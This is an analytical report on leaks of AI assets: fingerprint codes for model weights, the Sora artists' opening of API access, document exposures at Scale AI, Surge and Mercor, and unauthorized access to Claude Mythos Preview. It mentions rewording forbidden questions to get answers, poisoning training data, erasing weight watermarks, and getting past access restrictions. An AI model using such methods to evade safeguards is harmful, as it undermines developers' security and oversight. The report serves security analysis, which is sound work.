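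After a leak, the developer scores every recipient, using only the places where the leaked copy has a 1. If the probability of a 1 at a place was p, a recipient who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a recipient who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). Sharing a rare mark counts for much more than sharing a common one. If 1% of recipients were expected to have a 1, a match adds about 10 points and a mismatch subtracts 0.1, whereas if half were expected to have one, a match adds 1 point and a mismatch subtracts 1.

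An innocent recipient's score averages zero because the gains and losses tend to cancel out. The people who made the leaked copy tend to score higher, because every 1 in it must have come from at least one of them. The developer accuses anyone whose score passes a set threshold.

Tardos proved that this works if the code has length

m = 100c²k, where k = ln(n/ε), rounded up.

Here m is the number of bits, c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, n is the number of recipients, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. With 256 recipients, up to three colluders and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false accusation, n/ε is 256,000, its natural logarithm is about 12.5, and k is 13. The code needs 100 × 9 × 13 = 11,700 bits, compared with 8 when nobody colludes. The chance that all three colluders escape is below 1 in 11,000.

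The length increases far more with extra colluders than with extra recipients. Guarding against six colluders instead of three raises it to 46,800 bits, while going from 256 recipients to a million raises it only to 18,900.

Tardos's formula also gives a longer code than necessary. In the example, an accusation requires a score above 780 points, and the standard deviation of an innocent recipient's score is at most about 108, so an innocent recipient would have to score more than seven standard deviations above average to be accused. Blayer and Tassa proved that a code about four times shorter is enough. Their simulations suggest that in practice it can be at least 16 times shorter, or about 730 bits in this example.

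Part of the proven reduction in code length comes from letting more guilty people escape. The reasoning is that pirates usually reoffend, so a distributor who misses them once will probably catch them later. That makes sense for films, but with model weights the first leak may be the only one that matters, so a developer would do better to keep the longer code.

A model with 70 billion weights has plenty of room for an 11,700-bit code, with about 6 million weights available for each bit. Making the marks last is harder. Tardos's proof assumes that colluders can change the code only where their copies differ, but anyone who holds a model's weights can alter all of them without an accomplice.

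If a mark is a small change in the fourth decimal place of a weight, compressing the model by rounding that weight to two decimal places will probably erase the mark. Further training also shifts the weights. Stacking layers, as wolfram did, moves them around, so the developer would first have to work out which part of the original model it was looking at. The developer can make the marks stronger or repeat them across many weights, but stronger marks are more likely to make the model worse.

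### What the marks in the two leaks could show

Mensch said in his post that the leaked Mistral model was watermarked, but not how the mark worked or whether it helped identify the leaker. "Watermarked" can also mean that every copy carries the same mark, which would let Mistral recognise the model as its own but not tell one customer's copy from another's. Mensch knew that the leaker worked for a customer, but he could have learned this without a mark, for instance from the customer.

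The LLaMA leak is also unclear on this point. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier that Meta had put there to trace leaks, and that Meta had taken no visible action. No other account confirms this, and it is hard to reconcile with Di Ferrante's finding that the leaked model was identical to the official one, unless the identifier was in an accompanying file and not in the weights. A leaker could easily remove that kind of identifier by leaving the file out.

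Even a fingerprint that survives every modification to the model can only deter leaks, and only if recipients know about it and have something to lose. A customer that depends on Mistral for its products might guard its copy more carefully if it knew that Mistral could trace a leak. An employee about to leave that customer has less reason to worry, and a thief has none, because the fingerprint would identify the customer whose copy was stolen.

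A fingerprint shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If 40 people at a company can open the same file, the fingerprint narrows the search to them, and the company needs its own access records to find out which of them was responsible.

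## The artists who opened Sora to the public

On November 26, 2024, a group of artists whom OpenAI had invited to try Sora, its unreleased video generator, gave the public free use of it. They put up a web page where anyone could generate short videos from written descriptions, and posted a letter accusing OpenAI of using artists as unpaid testers and publicists. The page worked for about three hours. Visitors never got the model's weights, so OpenAI could end the leak by cutting off access, which Mistral could not do once its customer's copy was online.

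### Three hours on a Tuesday

The group called itself "PR Puppets" and put its page on Hugging Face. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked*, visitors could make videos up to 10 seconds long at up to 1080p. TechCrunch's reporter found a long queue, but several people posted their results on X. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, quotes one of them urging others to hurry because the page could go down at any time.

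OpenAI had cut off access by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time. The group says this happened after three hours, so the page probably opened at about 9 a.m. Eastern, or 6 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Many of the people who could have stopped it were presumably not yet at work. In *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, Elwes (2024), one of the organisers, counts 217 videos made in that time, or about one every 50 seconds.

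OpenAI disabled the page and suspended Sora for every artist in the early-access programme. A spokesperson confirmed to Goldman that the company had "temporarily paused user access" while it investigated. Elwes, Akten and colleagues say in *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the letter on the page, that OpenAI had offered access to about 300 artists. The group behind the leak had around 20 members, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. If both figures are right, about 280 artists lost access because of a leak they took no part in.

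The group was anonymous at first but added names to its page during the day. The letter eventually listed 17 names, some of them duos or collectives, and mentioned other testers who stayed anonymous. More than 600 people had signed it by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). But the group had invited any sympathetic reader to sign, so the total doesn't show what testers in the programme thought.

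### How the page worked

The artists had API access to Sora, and visitors could use that access through the group's page. When a visitor typed a description, the page sent it to OpenAI with a tester's access token, then displayed the resulting video.

The developer Tibor Blaho examined the page's code and found that it sent the same fixed credentials with each request, as The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports. Visitors were therefore using the artists' access and didn't need their own OpenAI accounts.

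The code the artists posted was for the web page. The group's Hugging Face profile, *PR Puppets*, lists one app and no models or datasets. Some reports nevertheless described the incident as a leak of Sora itself. Artnet's *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter*, for instance, reports that the artists leaked Sora's code.

OpenAI could stop the page without Hugging Face's help. In principle, it could have cancelled only the tokens the page was using, but another sympathetic artist could then have supplied a new one, and OpenAI could not know how many other artists sympathised. Suspending everyone's access prevented this, but it also shut out artists who had kept to the terms. A developer with good usage logs and a limit on each tester's requests has less need to suspend everyone.

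### What stayed public

Visitors kept the videos they had saved or posted. Outsiders learned something new from them, because the public had previously seen mostly clips that OpenAI had chosen. While Sora was open, visitors could try their own prompts and judge the failures as well as the successes.

The page's code also revealed some of OpenAI's plans. Blaho concluded that Sora came in several versions and that the page was probably using a faster one called "turbo". The code contained references to preset visual styles and hints of abilities that OpenAI had not announced.

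The number of videos is consistent with a faster version of Sora. TechCrunch notes that the version shown in February 2024 reportedly took more than 10 minutes to make a one-minute clip. At that rate, making 217 10-second clips one at a time would have taken over six hours. They took three hours, so OpenAI either had sped up the model or was running several requests at once.

A competitor might have found these details mildly useful. The possible harm to the public was that a visitor could have tried to make a convincing fake of a real person. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had recently said Sora's release was waiting partly for work on safety and impersonation, so the group had opened a model whose safeguards its developer considered unfinished. Still, the exposure was small. The 217 videos add up to at most 36 minutes of footage, and most of the samples users posted on X carried OpenAI's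 visible watermark. Someone running their own copy of the weights could have made far more footage, without a watermark.

### The artists' complaints and OpenAI's answer

Elwes and colleagues objected to how OpenAI ran the programme, not to AI as a tool for art. They pointed out that OpenAI would hardly have invited them if they had opposed using AI in art.

Their most prominent complaint was that hundreds of artists were finding bugs, giving feedback and making experimental work without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. They also said that OpenAI had promised them a role as red-teamers. Labenz heard that other testers of GPT-4 got $100 an hour. If that is correct, OpenAI had paid at least some red-teamers before.

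OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that no artist had to give feedback or even use Sora. It said it had been glad to offer free access and would keep supporting artists through grants, events and other programmes. This answers any suggestion that OpenAI forced artists to work, but it doesn't settle whether they should have been paid. In the same statement, OpenAI credited hundreds of artists with shaping Sora's development and helping it decide which features and safeguards to prioritise, which is work that companies commonly pay people to do.

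In their letter, the artists also complained that OpenAI would screen films by only a few competition winners and would pay them little compared with the publicity it gained. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), a tester who entered the competition put the prizes at around $1,500 and agreed that they were low.

The group's term for using artists to make a product look good was "art washing." OpenAI did use artists in its publicity. Its page *Sora first impressions* collects praise from people with early access, including Josephine Miller, a creative director in London, who said Sora could bring to life ideas that had been technically impossible for her. Nothing suggests that Miller was insincere, but such a page includes only the views of satisfied testers.

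The letter's remaining complaint was that artists needed OpenAI's approval before sharing anything they had made with Sora, which would explain why the public heard little from dissatisfied testers. OpenAI told TechCrunch that artists' only duties were to use Sora responsibly and to keep confidential details private while it was in development. The company did not explain what "responsibly" meant or which details were confidential. The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI's contracts with other testers treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, and if the artists' agreement did the same, they would have had to keep every video private until OpenAI approved its release.

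### Artists who disagreed

The tester who wrote in Domus remembers the terms differently and called them "more than fair". In that account, artists could publish what they made as long as they respected intellectual property, and they did not have to report bugs or promote OpenAI. Free use of Sora gave testers an advantage over other professionals, and OpenAI paid for some testers to travel and show their work, which was valuable exposure for an artist who was not famous.

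It is hard to say who is right about approval. OpenAI may have changed the rules over the months, or given different artists different terms. The Domus writer may also have thought of approval as a formality. Neither side seems to have published the agreement, which would have settled the question.

The writer shared many of the letter's aims, called for generative AI to be open source, and criticized OpenAI for Sora filters that blocked harmless requests. The writer's main objection was to the letter's call for artists to switch to open-source video tools. These tools need powerful hardware and technical skill, and the writer could not afford to switch. Elwes and colleagues had acknowledged this problem and asked the makers of such tools to solve it.

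André Allen Anjos, a musician who performs as RAC, was another tester who did not join the protest. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* reports that he told the Washington Post most of the artists were "excited about being involved", although an NDA limited what he could say. The NDA weakens his testimony a little, because it is easier to praise a programme under such limits than to criticise it in detail. But nothing obliged him to defend OpenAI, and about 14 out of every 15 artists took no part in the leak, which supports his account.

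### Breach of trust or labour protest

OpenAI had given the artists credentials for their own use, and they used them to give strangers access to Sora. This can hardly have been "responsible" use, whatever the term meant. They did it knowingly; Elwes writes that the group decided to "burn their tokens", giving up its access to Sora and any future OpenAI programme. The Domus writer points out that its members had also enjoyed the benefits for months before they objected.

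The leak can also reasonably be called a labour protest, because a group of unpaid testers acted together, published demands and accepted a personal loss. An ordinary strike would have achieved nothing. OpenAI did not require the artists to do any work, as it said in its defence, so they had nothing to withhold except perhaps their good opinion. If 20 of them had quietly stopped using Sora, the company might not have noticed.

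They could have published the letter without opening the page. That would have spared the other artists their suspension and made the argument about pay just as well, but the letter would probably have received less attention, since much of the day's coverage was about the chance to try Sora. Criticising OpenAI at all also carried some legal risk, because nobody outside the company knew what it counted as confidential. The group declined to answer when Artnet asked whether it feared repercussions and whether OpenAI had the legal standing to stop artists from sharing their videos.

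The artists had motives beyond labour conditions. Elwes opened a statement two weeks after the leak by asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits if artists' work was not. This complaint about how AI companies obtain training data applies to every artist whose work they use, whether or not that artist tested Sora. Goldman also connects the protest with artists' wider anger over copyright. For those in the group who felt this way, the programme may have been mainly an opportunity to protest.

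The labour complaint explains much of the leak but does not justify the method. An artist unhappy with the terms of a voluntary programme can leave and say why, if the terms allow it. OpenAI did not make clear whether its terms allowed this, which is the strongest point in the group's favour.

### What might have prevented it

Paying the artists would have been cheap. At the $100 an hour that Labenz mentions, 10 hours of testing by each of 300 artists would have cost $300,000. OpenAI reportedly spent ten times that on Sora Selects, its showcase of short films by chosen artists.

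The evidence that paying the artists would have prevented the leak is mixed. Payment would have removed the letter's most prominent complaint and given the artists an income to lose. But the artist in Domus worked on the same unpaid terms and thought them fair, as presumably did many others who stayed out of the protest. Elwes's later statement hardly mentions money and focuses on training data, publicity and the programme's legal and creative limits, and an artist with those concerns might have leaked access even if paid.

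Freedom to publish would have addressed the complaint that OpenAI showed only flattering results. That complaint fits the protest best, because opening Sora let everyone make their own videos, while people who want to be paid do not usually give their employer's product away. If the artists could have posted their failed videos and criticized Sora, opening the page would have revealed much less. This is an inference from what the group did, and no member has said that such a freedom would have been enough. OpenAI would also have had to accept bad publicity for an unfinished product, but the protest brought that anyway.

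OpenAI could also have invited fewer artists, but that would have helped less than it seems. If 20 of the 300 artists were willing to leak and OpenAI had picked 30 at random, there would still have been an 89% chance of including at least one of the 20, and one artist's token is enough to run such a page. A lone artist might not have dared to act, though. Elwes thanks more than a dozen people, some of them anonymous, for drafting and editing the letter, and in a programme of 30 they might never have found one another.

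Screening out likely critics would have lowered the risk of a leak more, but it would also have made the testing worse. Developers ask artists to try an unfinished tool to find out what is wrong with it, and the artists most willing to complain to OpenAI are likely to include many who would also complain in public. Admitting only enthusiasts would also have proved the group right, because the programme would have been closer to advertising than to testing.

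### Sora after the leak

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users within two weeks of the leak, so the artists had given away something that would soon be on sale. ChatGPT Pro, the subscription the Domus writer recommended for Sora, cost $200 a month. The leak may not have affected the timing, since there were already reports that a faster version was coming. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reports that most users could not make videos of people at first, and that a small group of invited testers had fuller use.

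OpenAI continued to work with artists. RightsTech's *Sora Heralds a New Form of Filmmaking* (2025) describes short films by the 10 artists and teams in Sora Selects and reports that OpenAI had invested $3 million in the project. In March 2025, OpenAI's online forum hosted *Sora Alpha Artists* (2025), a talk by the media artist Will Selviz.

Neither is good evidence that the protest changed anything. By February 2025, OpenAI's staff had been building relationships with the Sora Selects artists for 10 months, so that work began long before the leak. Funding a few chosen filmmakers also doesn't address the letter's original complaint, which was that hundreds of people tested Sora and only a few were rewarded. OpenAI could have addressed it by paying testers a fee or giving them a written right to publish criticism.

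Sora was on the market for less than a year and a half. OpenAI released a second version with its own app in September 2025, but the product was no longer available from April 26, 2026, according to the notice now at the top of OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI had decided in March to shut it down because it used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, and its daily users had fallen from a peak of about a million to less than half that, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

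Sora may yet return under another owner. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* first reported this in October 2026, and 杨 (2026) gives the details in Chinese in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up founded by Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, former Sora research head Bill Peebles and former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The start-up would turn it into a professional tool for film-makers. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, which the artists never had.

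## Client documents exposed at Scale AI and Mercor

In 2020, workers who labelled images for Scale AI, a data vendor in San Francisco, posted pictures from inside other people's homes to online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. They only wanted help with their job and, unlike the artists who opened Sora, did not mean to cause a leak. Later leaks at data vendors exposed the AI developers themselves. In 2025 journalists found that Scale and its competitor Surge AI had left documents about developers' projects open to anyone with a link, and in 2026 another vendor, Mercor, had a breach.

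### Pictures from iRobot's test vacuum cleaners

The pictures came from development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum. iRobot sent them to Scale so that workers could mark the objects in each one to teach the robots to recognise obstacles. Workers in Venezuela then posted some of the pictures in private groups on Facebook and Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation.

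MIT Technology Review obtained 15 images. Its follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), mentions that one showed a child. iRobot had given Scale more than 2 million images, according to beSpacific's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, an extract from the original report. The 15 images are a tiny share of that total, but the journalists thought that others had probably leaked too.

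Eileen Guo, who reported the story, explains in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers were asking one another about strange shapes in homes very unlike those in Venezuela. The screenshot of the woman carried a note asking labellers not to tag it because it was there only for context. Since nobody had to label the image, iRobot could probably have blurred it or left it out without losing much.

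iRobot confirmed that the images were its own, informed the people in them and ended its contract with Scale. It promised measures to prevent a repeat, but did not answer Guo's questions about what they were. Scale said that the workers had broken their agreements, as Proteus Cyber's *Roomba Says Sensitive Pics Leaked Online* reports. But anyone who can see a picture on a screen can copy it, and a worker who is stuck on a task with nobody to ask has a reason to.

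iRobot employees and test users ran the robots at home, and some of the test users received gift cards worth $30 to $120. Nearly a dozen test users complained to the magazine afterwards. They had signed NDAs about the test, and in return iRobot had promised to vet its vendors and hold them to strict confidentiality. However, the forms they shared with the magazine never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images. iRobot replied that tests involving image labelling had their own terms.

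### Scale AI's open Google Docs

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had left confidential material from Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in Google Docs files that the public could open. The material included private emails and documents on training the clients' models. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider's journalists reviewed dozens of the files.

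Strangers could edit some of the files as well as read them. If such a file held instructions for raters, changing a few lines could have led many of them to reward the wrong answers until somebody noticed. Nothing suggests that anyone tried this.

Scale began restricting its documents after the report, according to *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (Blum, 2025), an article in the business magazine Inc. That stopped new visitors, but anyone who had already saved a copy still has it.

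### How a shared link exposes a file

The owner of a Google Docs file can limit access to listed accounts, in which case Google checks each visitor's login, or let anyone who has the link open it. The link contains a long random string that a stranger could hardly guess, so the file seems private as long as only the intended people have the link.

A link to a shared document rarely stays private for long. A worker pastes it into a group chat to ask a question, much as the workers in Venezuela shared pictures. Documents also link to one another, so a page of instructions for newcomers can lead to the rest of a project. Someone who leaves the project keeps the link, and the owner has no reliable record of who has used it.

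Anyone with the link can open the documents, just as anyone with the Sora artists' access tokens could use Sora, but the vendor cannot cancel the link for one person without cancelling it for everyone.

Sharing documents by open link is tempting for a vendor whose workforce is large and changes often. Suppose 2,000 workers use the same 30 documents, and each week 200 workers leave and 200 others arrive. A vendor that kept a separate access list for each document would have to make 400 × 30 = 12,000 changes a week, while one that used open links would make none.

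A vendor can reduce this work without using open links by putting all 2,000 workers in one group and sharing the documents with that group. This leaves 400 changes a week, which software can make automatically. The size of the workforce therefore explains why vendors use open links, but it is a weak excuse for doing so.

Even a careful access list shows only which accounts can open a file, not who is using them, so a client's instructions may reach someone the vendor never hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in data workers' accounts, including accounts on Outlier, Scale's own platform. Pay depends on where a worker lives, so people in low-wage countries have a reason to buy a European account.

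### Surge AI and the list Anthropic had not seen

A month after the Scale story, Business Insider found a similar problem at Surge AI, which had left files about its work for Anthropic on Google Drive, open to anyone with the link. Surge closed the files shortly after the journalists contacted it, and said it restricted documents by project and access level "where possible". beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reproduces part of the Business Insider story.

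The best-known file was a spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid when writing material to fine-tune Anthropic's model Claude. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a trained model's behavior. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 120 permitted sites, such as Harvard's and Bloomberg's, and over 50 banned ones, including Reddit and The New York Times. The reasons for the bans are unknown, although copyright is a likely one.

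The list embarrassed Anthropic because many of the permitted sites restrict how others may use their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar all told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic for this use. Anthropic responded that Surge had made the spreadsheet without its involvement and that it had not known the file existed. If so, Anthropic could not have asked Surge to protect it. A developer can track the documents it sends to a vendor, but the vendor's staff will also write their own, which may reveal just as much.

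Blum describes another open Surge file, which contained 83 pages of safety rules for workers who rated chatbots' answers. Under these rules, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to break into an office building if the user asks "how do I", but may give a general answer if the user asks how people do it. Surge, whose clients include Google and OpenAI, took the file down after Inc. asked about it.

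Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research. But its last update was dated July 16, 2024, only a year earlier, and it contained directions for contract workers on marking answers. Parts of it may well have been older. It is unclear which developer's models it applied to, if any in particular.

### How the attack on LiteLLM reached Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data and evaluate models. It confirmed a security breach in spring 2026, when its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that thousands of companies use to connect their programs to AI services, not with a carelessly shared link.

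A hacking group called TeamPCP used credentials stolen from a LiteLLM maintainer to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, a blog post about the breach, gives the date as March 24. Systems that installed either version also ran TeamPCP's code, which searched for passwords and keys that an attacker could use to log in to the company's other systems.

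The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, according to Briefly's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. That was long enough to affect many users, because people usually download LiteLLM millions of times a day. At 3 million downloads a day, for example, there would be about 83,000 in 40 minutes, although some would be of older, safe versions. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations.

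Soon afterwards Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, said it had Mercor's data. Security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, but Nolan notes that it was unclear how the gang got the data. Mercor has confirmed much less than Lapsus$ claims.

| Question | Mercor's account | The attackers' claims |
|---|---|---|
| How did it happen? | The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor, along with thousands of other companies | Lapsus$ says it targeted Mercor |
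| How much did they take? | No figure | Up to 4 terabytes |
| What did they take? | No full account | 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB database of users, and about 3 terabytes of stored files, including video interviews, passport scans and Social Security numbers |
| Did it include clients' secrets? | Not confirmed | Samples appear to include messages from Slack, the workplace chat service, and internal support tickets |

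The attackers have not always claimed 4 terabytes; The Record reported a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Extortionists also have a reason to exaggerate, because a victim may pay more if it fears a larger loss. But Lapsus$ probably had some of Mercor's data, because it published samples that seemed to come from inside the company, including two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

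If the breakdown is right, about 72% of the data by size was stored files such as interviews and identity documents. That makes the workers the most obvious victims, since they can't change their faces or dates of birth. Size is a poor guide to what a client lost, though, because a list of a developer's unreleased projects might take up less space than one second of video.

### What Mercor's clients did

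Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI did not, but Benzinga reports that it was checking whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets. OpenAI said its users' data was unaffected. Anthropic was also investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its findings. The security firm Halborn (2026) links the breach to unauthorised use of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

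Meta had still not resumed work by late July, according to a Chinese-language article on Mercor's finances, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Yet Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), twice its valuation before the breach.

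Mercor may have grown partly because its repairs satisfied clients. Developers may also need expert data too badly to leave. Either way, a vendor deciding how much to spend on security will notice that Mercor kept growing after it lost one large client.

The lawsuits could still be expensive. Contractors filed five class actions, and The Next Web reports that one concerned more than 40,000 people. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since. The suits are about personal data, so even a win for the contractors would not establish what Mercor owes a developer whose plans have leaked. Developers would probably settle that question privately under their own contracts.

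### What a rival can learn

Developers pay people to improve what their models do badly, so the instructions given to those people point to the models' weaknesses. Surge's files showed that its work for Anthropic included making the model sound more human and cite documents more accurately. A rival could reasonably guess that Anthropic was dissatisfied with Claude's citations, and could advertise its own model's citations or hurry to improve them.

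Sets of prompts, the questions or tasks that workers give a model, show how a developer is dividing its spending among subjects. Suppose a rival finds 1,000 prompts, of which 450 are about tax law and 20 are about poetry. If each costs about the same to write and rate, the developer is spending more than 20 times as much on tax law as on poetry. The rival might conclude that the developer is planning a product for accountants.

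A rival can use a vendor's deadlines to estimate when a model will come out. If the vendor's workers must finish on March 15, and the developer's last two models came out about two months after that stage, the rival could reasonably expect the next one in mid-May and could move its own launch earlier.

Rating instructions are also useful because they describe what the developer considers a good answer, which can take experts months of trial and disagreement to work out. A rival that also obtained the finished examples could train its own model on them and save the cost of making them, though an established company would risk a lawsuit and might be wise to avoid stolen data. Reading a document that a vendor left open is less risky and harder to prove.

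Such guesses can also be wrong. A rival that studied Surge's spreadsheet might have taken it for Anthropic's policy on sources, although Anthropic says it had no part in the spreadsheet. A client may order a large batch of prompts because workers are cheap, not because the subject is a priority. The information also loses value once the model is on sale, because anyone can then test the model's citations or tax advice.

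Attackers could use the same material. Surge's rule about office buildings shows how to reword a forbidden question to get an answer, although a patient user could find that out by trying. Halborn raises the more serious possibility that someone who knows how OpenAI collects its training data could more easily poison it by planting bad examples for the model to learn from.

### Training material and testing material

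Nearly all the leaked material that journalists have confirmed was for training. Scale's files for Meta, Google and xAI concerned training, as did Surge's spreadsheet for Anthropic. Surge's 83-page guide told workers how to mark answers when training chatbots, whatever its later use. iRobot used the leaked images to train its object recognition, though they are easy to misclassify because they came from people testing a product.

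Mercor sells both training data and evaluations, and no public account establishes which kind of client material the attackers took, if any. None of these incidents is a confirmed leak of red-teaming results or of a pre-release model.

Data vendors do hold testing material, however. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, a market-research note, lists evaluation sets and prompts for unreleased models among the things that leading developers give these vendors. A vendor that leaves a folder of training prompts open could as easily expose a folder of test questions, since the two can look the same.

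If training prompts leak, the developer loses some secrecy but can still train on them. The developer would have to replace leaked test questions, though, because they can contaminate the training data of any model whose maker copies text from the web.

### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's other large clients then began to leave, although nobody had stolen anything. Google, described as Scale's largest client, planned to cut ties. It had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. That is about 13% of Scale's annual revenue, which Sacra estimates had reached $1.5 billion by the end of 2024.

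*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported on June 19 that OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale. The news about Scale's open documents came days later, so publicity over them cannot have prompted the decision.

Owning 49% of a company does not normally entitle a shareholder to read its customers' files, and Scale could have kept Meta's staff away from them. But a rival may learn a good deal without those files. Wang had run Scale while it worked for Meta's competitors, and he still knew what he had learned there after he moved to Meta. A large shareholder may also see sales figures, and a sudden rise in one client's spending could suggest that a new model is on the way.

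The clients' departures are fairly good evidence that developers fear this kind of exposure, but not that Meta misused anything. Sacra attributes the departures mainly to the sensitivity of client data. Other motives probably contributed. The work was changing, and some clients may have wanted different experts or disliked paying a company that Meta partly owned. Google and OpenAI would have had that last reason to leave even if Scale had held none of their secrets.

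While Google was leaving Scale, apparently for fear of what Meta might see, some of its confidential files there were open to anyone with the link, including Meta. Clients can react to a change of ownership because it is public, but they usually learn about a badly shared folder only when a journalist contacts them.

### Several rivals at one vendor

After leaving Scale, the big developers still shared a vendor. 茄子 lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main clients in 2026, and about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year came from companies that build AI models. Someone who breaks into a shared vendor may get several developers' plans at once, and each of those developers might buy the others' secrets. According to the blog post on the Mercor breach, Lapsus$ put the data up for auction.

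Developers often use several vendors, which raises the chance of a breach but reduces how much of their work each breach exposes. Suppose four developers each use a different vendor, and each vendor has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. Each developer then has a 2% chance of exposure. If all four instead divide their work equally among the same three vendors, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. A breach at one vendor would expose all four developers, but only a third of each one's work.

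The effect of dividing work among vendors depends on what leaks. Losing a third of a large dataset may be about a third as bad as losing all of it, so dividing the work makes little difference on average. But a single page can reveal a launch date. If each vendor needs to know the schedule, using three vendors instead of one nearly triples the chance that it gets out.

The 2% figure is invented, and a real vendor's risk would probably rise with each important client, because a break-in would yield more. A large vendor can also afford better security than a small one. Better security would not necessarily have helped in the LiteLLM incident, which affected thousands of companies of all sizes, but it should help with open folders and shared accounts.

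A vendor can limit the damage by keeping each client's files in a separate system with its own passwords. A stolen password would then open only one client's files. This costs more, and it does nothing about workers who move from one client's project to another's and remember the first client's instructions. Charnock and colleagues have the same worry about evaluators.

The same concentration exists in testing proper, as the breaches traced to Irregular's tests showed.

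Mercor predicts that AI developers' share of its revenue will fall below a third by 2030, as it sells more to other businesses. That would make it less vulnerable to losing a client like Meta, but it would not reduce the number of rival developers whose secrets it holds. That number may even grow, since Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. This may concern American developers that left Scale because Meta held a stake in it.

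## Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public largely because of its hacking abilities. A handful of hobbyists reportedly began using it the same day. One of them did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and the group used details from the Mercor breach to work out where to find Mythos Preview. They seem to have been curious rather than hostile, but they got past restrictions meant to keep attackers out.

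### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, Mythos Preview could find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it could also turn them into working attacks with little human help.

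The flaws Claude Mythos Preview found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could attack an older version of Firefox, starting from crashes found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could exploit four of the underlying bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so success did not mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer. In a separate test by outsiders, Mythos Preview became the first leading model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours.

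Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do, so Anthropic gave the model to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction.

### Who was allowed to use it

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They reached it through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they did not need the weights.

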